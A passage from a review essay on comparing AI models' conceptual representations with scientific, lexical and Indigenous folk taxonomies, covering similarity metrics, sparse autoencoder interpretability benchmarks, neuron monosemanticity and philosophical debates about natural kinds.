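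Some features of the norms would also be mistakes under another standard. One of the sets lists the bat as an atypical bird, so a model that separates bats from birds, as WordNet and biologists do, would score slightly lower. On this item, the American norms are closer to the Itza' Maya classification than to the scientific one.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by

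$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D,$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, and $D$ is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category. Lower is better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the human categories come without vectors, so calculating $D$ for them requires a model's vectors, and k-means works by searching for clusters with a small $D$. Categories that people drew up for other reasons could hardly win that comparison. The AMI and typicality scores are better evidence about how models differ from people.

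### Does human structure stay the same across cultures?

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, kept the items fixed and changed the task. They used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and estimated how similar people find them in three ways:

- In an earlier Belgian study, 1,003 Dutch-speaking students listed features of objects and animals, and four raters checked which features applied to which items.
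- 18 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, 200 times each.
- Ten other American workers rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

The measure of agreement, which resembles a squared correlation, is the share of variation in one set of distances that another set accounts for. Agreement was 0.96 between the Belgian features and the American choices, 0.84 between the features and the ratings, and 0.72 between the choices and the ratings. Suresh and colleagues conclude that human concepts of concrete objects are remarkably robust to differences in language, culture and task.

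They then gave the same three tasks to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

| GPT-3's task | Agreement with human features | With human choices | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Choices | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3 would count as closely aligned with people if judged only by its features, but not if judged only by its ratings. The inconsistency comes mainly from the ratings, since GPT-3's features and choices agreed with each other at 0.72, the same as the lowest human figure. Newer models may be more consistent, because GPT-3 is several generations old and asking models to reason step by step brought some of them closer to people.

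The claim about human cultures is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Belgian students and American online workers are both WEIRD populations, and Dutch and English are closely related languages. The choice of items also makes high agreement easy, because almost anyone will separate reptiles from tools. Suppose two groups both put items of the same kind at an average distance of 1 and items of different kinds at an average distance of 3. Individual pairs vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the variations in one group are unrelated to those in the other. The two groups' distances would still have a squared correlation of about 0.84, even though the groups agree only on which items are reptiles and which are tools.

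In Suresh and colleagues' data, the human choices and ratings both strongly separated living from nonliving things but showed little structure within each kind. Michigan students and the Itza' differed over which mammals belong together, such as whether a kinkajou belongs with monkeys. The two findings are compatible because Suresh and colleagues mostly measured a distinction that the Itza' would presumably make too. A stronger test of cultural stability would use 30 mammals or 30 birds and include people who live among them.

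### Replacing or correcting the hierarchy

*LCA-on-the-Line*, a 2024 paper by Jia Shi and colleagues, examined the mistakes that 75 image models made on ImageNet. The researchers measured how far each wrong answer was from the right one in WordNet, using the lowest category that contains both (their "lowest common ancestor", or LCA). Models whose wrong answers were closer to the right ones tended to be more accurate on five other image collections that looked quite different from the training photographs.

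The team then replaced WordNet with hierarchies that they built by clustering image models' own representations, and the relationship largely held. The result therefore doesn't depend on anything special about WordNet, and any tree that keeps similar-looking classes together might work. But the team measured accuracy on new images, so the result doesn't show that the hierarchies are interchangeable as descriptions of human concepts.

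Even when WordNet is the fixed standard, researchers have to decide which sense of a word each label refers to. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) tested how much this matters for models that learn from images and text in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has room for the many branches of a tree. They correlated the models' distances between the 100 CIFAR-100 classes with the distances in WordNet.

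An automatic mapping took the last word of each label and used the shortest path among its first three noun senses. For 13 classes the candidates included wrong senses, such as sealing wax for "seal", a sweater for "turtle" and baseball's home plate for "plate". Kim and colleagues corrected these by hand and recalculated the correlations. The table shows CLIP, which doesn't use hyperbolic space, and three of the seven hyperbolic models that other teams had released.

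| Model | Automatic mapping | Manual mapping |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | 0.358 | 0.370 |
| HyCoCLIP-B | 0.400 | 0.465 |
| MERU-B | 0.428 | 0.489 |
| MERU-L | 0.409 | 0.446 |

Every model's correlation rose by between 0.01 and 0.10 across all the versions tested, and the hyperbolic models stayed ahead of CLIP, but the size of their lead changed a lot. HyCoCLIP-B's lead over CLIP-B more than doubled, from 0.042 to 0.095. The order of the hyperbolic models also changed, with MERU-L falling from third of the seven to last. Results from the automatic mapping alone would have correctly shown that hyperbolic models match WordNet better than CLIP does, but would have misidentified which ones match it best.

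### Refitting models to human judgments

Some researchers transform a model's representations to fit human choices before scoring the model, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with image models. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that scores best after this transformation is the one most like the people who made the choices.

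Nobody knows which model is the right one for real people, so the researchers ran simulations in which the right model was known. They took 20 image models and fitted each to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They then picked one model to stand in for the human participants, generated artificial choices from it, and added as much randomness as people show. Next, they refitted all 20 models from scratch to part of this artificial data, including the one that had produced it, and tested how well each predicted the rest. If the method works, the model that produced the choices should predict them best.

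With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the model that had generated the data won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for picking at random. With 100,000 triplets it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80%. One version of CLIP repeatedly won when another model had generated the data, so the errors weren't random. Adding ten more models lowered the success rate to about 70%.

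Restricting the refitting made the right model easier to identify, but every model then predicted the real human choices less accurately. With the most flexible refitting, several models came close to the noise ceiling on the real data, and none was significantly better than all the others. A high score after refitting is therefore more like a successful probe than a match with the model's original distances.

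A flexible transformation can move a model towards whatever judgments researchers fit it to, so the same model might match American students after one refitting and the Itza' after another. To find out which population the model originally resembled, researchers would also need its scores from before the refitting.

### Context in similarity judgments

A fixed distance table also assumes that two things are equally similar whatever else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with photographs of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the cart and the canoe are both vehicles. When the reference image was a deer, people picked the canoe, because the other two photographs contain animals.

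Born and colleagues built a model in which the reference image changes how much each part of a representation counts. They took three image models, each in its original form and in a version trained with AligNet, and refitted all six to human choices with and without the reference image. Including it raised each model's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. For the AligNet version of DINOv2, accuracy was 57.7% before refitting, 59.8% after refitting without the reference image and 68.7% after refitting with it.

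Part of this gain comes from how the researchers built the task. In the original experiment, people saw eight images around a central one and chose the two most like it. The researchers then grouped those two with an unchosen image, which they counted as the odd one out. The participants never judged whether the two chosen images were similar to each other. The right answer therefore depended partly on the central image, and a model without access to it lacked relevant information.

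The choice of standard matters in other datasets too. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) report in a conference abstract, *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, that they trained image models on people's similarity ratings of household objects and medical images, with the ratings made in different contexts. The models' performance differed widely between contexts, though the abstract gives no figures.

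### Testing several standards together

Scoring a model against one taxonomy at a time can't show which taxonomy it follows, because the taxonomies overlap. Most of them put two kinds of duck close together. A better test is a regression that predicts the model's distance between items $i$ and $j$ from several standards at once:

$$d_{\text{model}}(i,j) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{\text{lexical}} + \beta_2 d_{\text{phylogenetic}} + \beta_3 d_{\text{folk}} + \beta_4 d_{\text{perceptual}} + \varepsilon.$$

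The lexical distance could come from WordNet, the phylogenetic from an evolutionary tree, the folk from a community's pile sorts, and the perceptual from ratings of how alike the items look. To find out what a standard adds, the researcher removes it from the regression and measures the drop in $R^2$, the share of variation explained. Wilson and Kemp used a similar approach to predict which birds share a folk name.

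Kim and colleagues give a small example with AI models, although they predicted WordNet distance from the model instead of the reverse. Hyperbolic models are supposed to represent how general a concept is by the length of its vector. In the hyperbolic model MERU-B, the angles between vectors explained 23.9% of the variation in WordNet distance, and adding differences in length explained only 0.1 percentage points more. The correlation with WordNet that looked like support for the hyperbolic design therefore came almost entirely from the angles, which ordinary models also have.

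Collinearity, or strong correlation among the predictors, can make such a regression misleading. So can measurement noise, which weakens a predictor that comes from a small number of people. To see how the two problems combine, suppose that a model's distances and WordNet's distances each correlate at 0.8 with a community's true folk distances, and that WordNet's distances have no further connection to the model.

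| Folk distances | $R^2$, folk only | $R^2$, WordNet only | $R^2$, both | Added by folk | Added by WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured without error | 64% | 41% | 64% | 23 points | 0 |
| Half the variation is noise | 32% | 41% | 47% | 6 points | 15 points |

Even with perfect measurement, a researcher who tested only WordNet would find a correlation of 0.64 and might conclude that the model had learned WordNet's hierarchy. The joint regression corrects this, but 41 of the 64 points are shared, and the regression alone can't determine which standard to credit for them. Noisy folk data reverses the answer, so that WordNet appears to add more than the folk distances do, because it is a clean measurement of something related to them.

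This is why each human table needs a noise ceiling. A researcher can build the folk table twice, from two halves of the participants, and use the agreement between the halves to estimate how reliable the full table is. If half the full table's variation is noise, even a model that matched the true folk distances perfectly would correlate with it at only about 0.71. By the standard formula, quadrupling the number of participants would reduce the noise from half the variation to a fifth. The ceiling estimate is also unreliable when there are too few responses. Born and colleagues estimated their ceiling from how often people gave the most common answer to comparable questions. If people are split evenly between two answers and the researcher has only two responses per question, that method gives a ceiling of 75%, even though nobody could do better than 50%.

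As with Wilson and Kemp's birds, pairs that share an item aren't independent evidence, so Kim and colleagues shuffled the class labels many times and compared the real result with the results from the shuffled labels.

Choosing items that the taxonomies classify differently would reduce collinearity, much as Avitan and Golan recommend stimuli for which competing models make different predictions. Researchers could use falcons, hawks and parrots to tell appearance apart from ancestry, and bats and otters to tell ancestry apart from habitat or way of life. A list of only such cases would exaggerate how much the standards disagree, as the dolphin did in the five-animal example, so researchers should also report results for an ordinary sample of local species.

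None of the existing comparisons scored a model against the folk taxonomy of an Indigenous community such as the Tzeltal or the Itza'. Shani and colleagues used American norms, Suresh and colleagues used Belgian and American participants, and Shi and Kim and their colleagues used WordNet.

Filling that column would require care in how the items are presented to the model. English bird names already contain a classification, since "turkey vulture" and "black vulture" share a word while "hawk" and "falcon" don't. A language model given those names could match an English lexical standard for that reason alone. Photographs avoid this problem but leave out calls and habits, which people may use to group birds. Running the regression separately with names, photographs and written descriptions of behaviour would show whether the same standard fits best each time.

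## What does this imply for interpretability benchmarks?

Interpretability benchmarks usually score a model's features one at a time instead of comparing tables of distances. For example, a researcher might train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), get several thousand features, and want to know how many stand for something people would recognise. That count depends on a category system as much as an RSA score does, although the system is often harder to spot.

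### Matching features to labels

The historical model for these benchmarks is Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the areas showing each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit of an image network, they took the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the marked areas for every concept:

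$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

Suppose a unit is strongly active over 100 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 100 pixels, and the two areas share 8. The score is 8/192, or about 0.042. The threshold was 0.04, so the unit would count as a wheel detector. A unit that matched nothing on the list didn't count as interpretable.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, bring this idea to SAEs. They record whether each feature is active or inactive for each photograph and compare the result with human annotations, using the score

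$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

SAEs often split one concept across several features, so the method can combine features to match a label. It picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the photographs that feature covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when the score no longer improves. If 100 photographs show a striped belly and one feature is active for 60 of them and no other photographs, $F_1$ is 0.75. If a second feature covers 30 more, plus 5 photographs without a striped belly, $F_1$ rises to 0.92.

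A feature can match a label by coincidence. For example, a feature that responds to reeds may match the label "striped" if striped birds often sit in them. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on and off as expected. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these edits, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes. Of all the metrics they tested, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This is a good argument for using human labels, because a metric that gives random features a good score is a poor measure of what an SAE has learned.

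But someone still has to write the labels. The bird attributes come from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Its makers took the attributes from an online guide for identifying birds and had Mechanical Turk workers apply them to the photographs. A high score shows that an SAE has features for what English-speaking birdwatchers look for, such as belly patterns and beak shapes. The list leaves out other ways people might classify birds, such as by whether they fly low or are considered a bad omen.

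Automatic explanations don't rely on a fixed list of concepts. A language model reads the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and predicts which new inputs will activate the feature. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored single neurons (the network's own units) this way, and a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and even a vague description like "animals" would exclude most random passages. Free descriptions can cover groups that have no single name, but the categories come from the model that writes them. That model may miss a grouping that is obvious to a Tzeltal farmer, or need a long phrase for it.

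### Testing a hierarchy without a reference

A benchmark can also test how features relate to one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) sets seven requirements for a broad "parent" feature and its narrower "children", and gives a way to score each one without a correct hierarchy to compare against.

| Requirement | Example | Score |
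|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Images that activate "tennis" have something in common | Average similarity of the images, weighted by activation |
| Abstractness | "Tennis" is broader than "tennis racket" | Share of links where the parent's images are less alike than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | "Racket" and "serve" are related | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
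| Activation implication | If "racket" is active, so is "tennis" | Share of the child's active images where the parent is also active |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is at least as strong as "racket" | Share of images where this holds, if both are active |
| Frequent refinement | A tennis image usually activates something narrower | Share of the parent's active images with an active child |
| Conditional correlation | A stronger "racket" goes with a stronger "tennis" | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

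These scores still depend on a standard. An image model calculates which images are similar, and its calculations replace the judgments of a dictionary or a community. To validate the scores, Grandien and colleagues applied three of them to ImageNet's WordNet hierarchy and found that the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of links. This is evidence that the abstractness score can detect a hierarchy like WordNet's. The researchers also say that the scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people.

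Activation implication matters because SAEs often violate it. David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. In their example, a feature for words that begin with S is active for most such words but not for "short", because a separate feature for "short" represents that information instead.

The cause is the pressure to use few features at a time. Suppose a model represents a dog as $a + d$, where $a$ is what all animals share and $d$ is what is specific to dogs. An SAE can have one feature for $a$ and another for $d$, and use both for every dog. Or it can have a single dog feature for $a + d$ and use the animal feature only for other animals. Both reconstruct the dog perfectly. For 100 animals of which 20 are dogs, separate features require 120 activations and the merged feature only 100, so training favours merging. The "animal" feature is then inactive for dogs,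 and someone using it to find animals would miss every dog.

Grandien and colleagues also describe "soft" absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. They found many such cases in every type of SAE they could score.

### Mostly two levels

They trained six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 (an image model that learns without captions) and Gemma-4 E2B, a small multimodal model from Google. For all but one type, they had to build the hierarchy themselves by linking a child feature to a parent that was active at least 90% of the time when the child was. This makes a high implication score nearly automatic, so the other scores are more informative about the SAEs. The table gives the average number of features at each level for CLIP. It leaves out one type that had no hierarchy because its features were almost never active together.

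| SAE | Top level | Second level | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 161 | 1,880 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE, which penalises separate groups of features | 139 | 833 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 84 | 926 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity limits | 371 | 1,823 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE, with a built-in hierarchy | 361 | 5,776 | 0 |

Even the standard SAE had child features that were more specific than their parents and similar to one another, but parents were often active without any child, and the strengths of parents and children were poorly matched. The SAE with nested sparsity limits did best overall. It learns to reconstruct an image from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. It put roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds. It also put angels under birds, presumably because of their wings. Another parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards.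 Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, where these things share the word "pool", so the grouping follows a standard based on English words.

Mark Muchane and colleagues proposed the H-SAE in 2025. Two of them had also worked on Park and colleagues' study of WordNet categories in Gemma. In an H-SAE, each parent feature has its own small SAE containing its children, so a child can be active only when its parent is. The team reported that this improved both reconstruction and interpretability in tests on language models.

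The version that Grandien and colleagues trained had 361 parents with exactly 16 children each. The SAE activated parents and children consistently, as designed, but the hierarchy made little sense. Parents were usually more specific than their children, and one parent for kitchens and living rooms had children with no clear connection to either. An SAE can therefore satisfy activation implication perfectly with meaningless categories. These SAEs were trained on images, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it is a good reason never to report the implication score alone.

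Another difficulty is that an SAE's features depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some added information the smaller SAE had missed. They also trained an SAE on another SAE's features, and it split many of them into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small SAEs are incomplete, and the features of large ones aren't the smallest units of meaning.

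Brent Berlin and colleagues had a similar problem when they counted Tzeltal plant categories, but they could settle on the generic rank. An SAE has no equivalent rank, so a researcher who reports that 60% of features match human concepts should also report the size of the SAE and the rank of those concepts.

### What folk categories would do to these scores

Folk taxonomies are a useful check on these benchmarks because they show the categories people actually use, including untidy ones. A benchmark that marks such categories as failures measures something narrower than human concepts.

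Many folk groups, such as the Tzeltal group of three kinds of vulture, have no name. Suppose a benchmark has 10 photographs of each of these kinds and 100 of other birds, and its labels are species names and "bird". A feature that is active only for the 30 vultures gets an $F_1$ of 0.5 against any one vulture species and 0.375 against "bird". A strict threshold would classify the feature as uninterpretable, although it fits the group perfectly. A lenient one, like Network Dissection's, would wrongly label it a detector for a single species.

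Klotz and colleagues' method has the same gap, because it combines several features to match one label but never several labels to match one feature. Its score averages over labels, so it would give the vulture feature little credit. Grandien and colleagues' interpretability score handles this case better, since it doesn't require the feature to have a name. To check whether people recognize the group, researchers could ask them to sort a mix of photographs that activate the feature and photographs that almost do.

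Residual categories, such as "bug" in English or *sagbot* (roughly, useless plants) in Sinama, cause a different error. Their members are leftovers, so images of them need not be alike. "Bug" could therefore get a low sibling similarity score, and the benchmark would treat it as a spurious grouping. It might score no higher than two unrelated features in the standard SAE on CLIP, which have a similarity of about 0.61. A better test would check the category's boundary by seeing whether the feature stays inactive for creatures that people put in other categories. Without such a test, a researcher could excuse any messy feature by calling it residual.

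Folk taxonomies are also shallow. Tzeltal speakers put most animals only two or three steps below "animal", whereas WordNet puts "dog" seven steps below it. Grandien and colleagues describe the hierarchies of most SAEs as "mostly shallow", which they are compared with WordNet, but a benchmark that rewards depth would penalize a model for having a hierarchy like the Tzeltal one. It could also reward duplication, since about 1,700 features in the deepest of the SAEs overlapped heavily with a sibling, mostly at the lower levels. H-SAE's fixed 16 children per parent don't suit a folk taxonomy either, because the Tzeltal bird category has 110 generics and most generics have no children.

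Categories that cut across one another are harder to handle. Grandien and colleagues allow a feature to have several parents, so a dolphin could come under both "mammal" and "sea animal". But each parent has to be active nearly every time the child is. Suppose Sinama speakers class half the vines in a collection as useless plants, 30% as wood plants and 20% as food plants. No parent would be active for 90% of the vines, so the benchmark would wrongly treat "vine" as unrelated to all three. Researchers could avoid this by giving the model context, such as what someone is using the plant for, and checking whether the active parent changes with it.

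Exceptions could produce false reports of absorption. Suppose that a model's "mammal" feature is active for mice and dogs but not for bats. By WordNet or biology, "bat" has absorbed "mammal", but the same activations are correct by the Tzeltal classification, where bats aren't mammals. Researchers can train a probe to check whether the model still represents the bat as a mammal elsewhere, but they have to decide whether to label bats as mammals in the probe's training data. First letters are safer than animals for measuring absorption, because everyone agrees that "short" begins with S.

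A few exceptions can put a concept in the wrong place in a hierarchy. For example, people call the scrub oak an oak and a shrub, but not a tree. If 5 of 100 oaks in a collection are scrub oaks, the "tree" feature can be active for 95% of the oaks, and the "oak" feature for every scrub oak. The links from "oak" to "tree" and from "scrub oak" to "oak" both pass the 90% threshold, so the scrub oak ends up under "tree", even though the "tree" feature is never active for it. A benchmark should therefore check each feature against all its ancestors, not just its immediate parent.

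Activation dominance may even conflict with how people use categories. Grandien and colleagues treat activation as strength of evidence, and there can't be more evidence that something is a robin than that it is a bird. But if activation reflects how readily a category comes to mind, "robin" should often be stronger than "bird" for people like the Itza' Maya, who usually name the generic, and weaker for the American students who just said "bird". A benchmark that always requires the parent category to be stronger would then favour the students' way of naming things.

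### Does each neuron have one job?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Two recent lines of work argue that such neurons are rarer than researchers thought, and both depend on a judgment about which concepts are related.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the share depends partly on what someone views as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count together. It also depends on how many of the weak activations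 are counted. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Cammarata thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's training history connects "iy" to "do it yourself", though someone who saw only the end result might call them unrelated. This history is stronger evidence than a rater's impression, and it doesn't require a taxonomy of concepts, although someone still has to judge whether each step is close to the last.

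Tigges and colleagues make a similar choice in the companion paper. How a neuron is classified can depend on what counts as a single concept, so they group its activations by what it does in the network, tracing which neurons drive it and which use its output. By this standard, most neurons in another Qwen model have one function or one that clearly dominates. The grouping still needs a rule for when two circuits are similar enough to count as one, but that rule is about how the network works rather than anyone's vocabulary. However, the result provides less evidence about human concepts, since a neuron could have one function and still serve a category that no community uses.

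Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept in one context and a different one in another without ever adding both together.

One of their examples shows how much the standard matters. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Classifying the neuron's behavior by topic gives two unrelated jobs, while classifying it by output gives one. But that single job depends on English, since in Spanish the Gospel's author is Juan and the program is still called John the Ripper.

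Other taxonomies could raise or lower the count. A neuron that responds to bats, swallows and moths covers three biological classes, but the Anindilyakwa word *wurrajija* includes all three. An English-speaking rater might also accept them as "flying animals". A neuron for red mahogany and the east wind would probably seem arbitrary to the same rater, but some Itza' would know the tradition that connects them.

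We don't know how much the totals would change, because a figure like 1% leaves out pairs of concepts that raters judged to be related. Suppose that a neuron adds two distinguishable concepts in 10% of cases, and that raters call the pair unrelated in only a tenth of those. If another community saw no connection in half of the remaining pairs, the figure would rise from 1% to 5.5%. To find out, researchers could show the same pairs to people from several populations, mixed with pairs drawn at random. The random pairs are needed because people can often find a connection between two things if they look for one.

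## On what grounds could one standard be preferred?

Philosophers and AI researchers have defended at least five views about where a benchmark's categories should come from, and these views can lead to different standards for the same model.

### The world's own structure

Khalidi writes in *Natural Kinds* that scientific taxonomy aims at classification schemes "that conform to nature's own". If biologists have found such a scheme, it has an obvious claim to be the standard, even if people group animals differently in everyday speech.

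The philosopher Richard Boyd explained how a category could be natural without an essence that every member shares. In his account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties held together by shared causes. American robins tend to have reddish breasts, lay blue eggs and eat worms because they share ancestors and breed with one another. An albino robin lacks the reddish breast but is still a robin. The shared causes are also why someone who learns a new fact about a few robins can expect it to be true of others.

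*Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, an essay on an internet forum, similarly argues for grouping dolphins with monkeys, squirrels and horses, because this predicts more about dolphins than grouping them with salmon and sharks does. But dolphins and tuna also share properties for a reason, since swimming fast favours a streamlined body. Boyd's account therefore seems to allow more than one natural grouping.

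Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". If that's right, perhaps nobody needs to choose a standard, because good models will converge on it.

Their main measure takes each item's nearest neighbours in two models and counts how many appear in both lists. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones agreed more with each other. More capable language models also agreed more with image models when given captions for the pictures the image models received. This agreement between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the models still shared at most 1.6 of ten neighbours on average.

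Huh and colleagues also show what an ideal model might converge to. If every picture and sentence recorded the same events without losing information, certain learning methods would give items $a$ and $b$ the similarity

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)},$$

plus a constant. This is high when two things occur together more often than chance. Suppose bats appear in 1% of scenes, caves in 2% and both in 0.5%. The ratio is 25, so bats and caves would be very similar. Kangaroos and opossums are both marsupials, but they live on different continents and would get a low score. Even if the hypothesis is true, then, the models needn't converge on biological classification.

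Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that some similarity scores rise as models get wider and deeper, even for unrelated representations. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which items they paired and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between the language models' capability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of the models' overall similarity structure, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

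*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement on relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but agreement on distances is much weaker. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such conflicting results to different criteria for what counts as alignment. This matters for choosing a taxonomy because folk and scientific systems already tend to agree on close neighbours, while the harder disputes, such as where to put bats, are about broader groups.

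Models could also agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, against 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is one of several inflated measures, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the word for "dragon" is near the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese models, although dragons do not exist.

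Matching similarities also can't settle what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. Suppose a feature is active for bats and, at dusk, for swallows. It could stand for "bat" and sometimes be wrong, or it could correctly stand for "small flier at dusk". We couldn't determine which by finding the same feature in ten models.

### Many classifications, equally real

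The philosopher John Dupré accepts that categories can be real but denies that there is one correct set. In this view, which he calls promiscuous realism, many classifications can cut across one another and still describe real groups.

Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that biology doesn't define some everyday categories, such as "whale" and "fish." English speakers usually don't call dolphins whales because dolphins are too small, even though the other toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales. Definitions of fish based on gills and cold blood also have exceptions. Some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only 10% of its oxygen through its gills.

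Dupré thinks the discovery that whales are mammals gave people no good reason to stop calling them fish. Children could have learned that whales are mammalian fish. He once argued that whales are fish, but now accepts that they aren't, because almost all educated speakers refuse to call them that. So what an everyday word correctly applies to can change even when the animals don't. In the 18th century, Oliver Goldsmith thought it wisest to go along with people who called whales, tortoises and oysters fish.

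The obvious objection is that this allows any grouping. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, rejects Dupré's argument and defends a more unified conception of species. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, keeps the pluralism but adds two tests. A classification fails if it doesn't serve its purpose, or if a rival serves that purpose better. Astrology groups the sun and moon with the planets to predict people's lives, and it fails the first test because no grouping of those objects can do that. Taylor also concludes that "fish" isn't a legitimate category even in everyday use, which seems too strong, since the word works well enough at a fishmonger's.

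In *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, Ludwig uses evidence from folk classification to suggest a different limit. Some categories are stable clusters, in which a few properties reliably predict the rest. A hunter who thinks about danger and a zoologist who thinks about DNA will pick out the same jaguars, because the properties they rely on occur together. This explains why people with different interests often agree, which would be surprising if categories were only conventions.

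The same test supports some folk categories that biologists reject. The Itza' category that includes both bats and birds supports many predictions, because both have light bones and a high metabolism, spread seeds and face some of the same predators. By contrast, *bol lu'*, a Tzeltal category for inedible, poisonous and unknown mushrooms, predicts little except that people shouldn't eat them. *Tsa' wakax*, a Tzeltal kind of small brownish mushroom that grows in grassland from June to October, falls between these cases. It may be a stable cluster in highland Chiapas but not elsewhere, so Ludwig argues that stability depends partly on which environments matter to the people classifying.

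A benchmark could use this idea by hiding a property, such as what an animal eats, and testing how well a category predicts it. This test would exclude most arbitrary groupings, but it would also exclude *bol lu'*, which people do use. It therefore identifies categories that predict well, which are not necessarily the ones people use.

### The people a model serves

If the aim is for a model to understand its users, the users' own concepts seem the natural standard. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. For example, a young child who thinks that a taller glass always holds more will disagree with an adult about how to divide juice, even if both want to be fair. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), argues formally that a system that infers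 what people want from what they do can get their values systematically wrong if it ignores how their concepts differ from its own.

Folk classification provides a practical case. Suppose a Sinama speaker tells a gardening robot to clear the *sagbot*, meaning the useless plants. A robot that has learned the dictionary translation, "herb", might pull up the vegetables because it has the wrong category, even though it has the right goal.

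Rane and colleagues assume that people already share much of how they conceive of the world. For animals and plants, this assumption is fair for many generics but weaker for broader groups. "The people a model serves" may therefore have no single set of concepts to align with.

Averaging can hide disagreement between users. Suppose 70 of 100 users put the bat at distance 1 from the mouse and 3 from the swallow, and the other 30 do the reverse. The average distances are 1.6 and 2.4, so a model improves its rank correlation by following the majority, just as it would if the minority didn't exist. If the users split evenly, both averages are 2. That puts the bat midway between the mouse and the swallow, as the Tzeltal classification does, though none of these users put it there.

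Perspectivists in machine learning therefore want to keep individual annotators' answers, or at least the share who gave each answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes their argument that combined labels often misrepresent a population even when researchers recruit diverse annotators. In the bat example, the answer key would record the 70–30 split.

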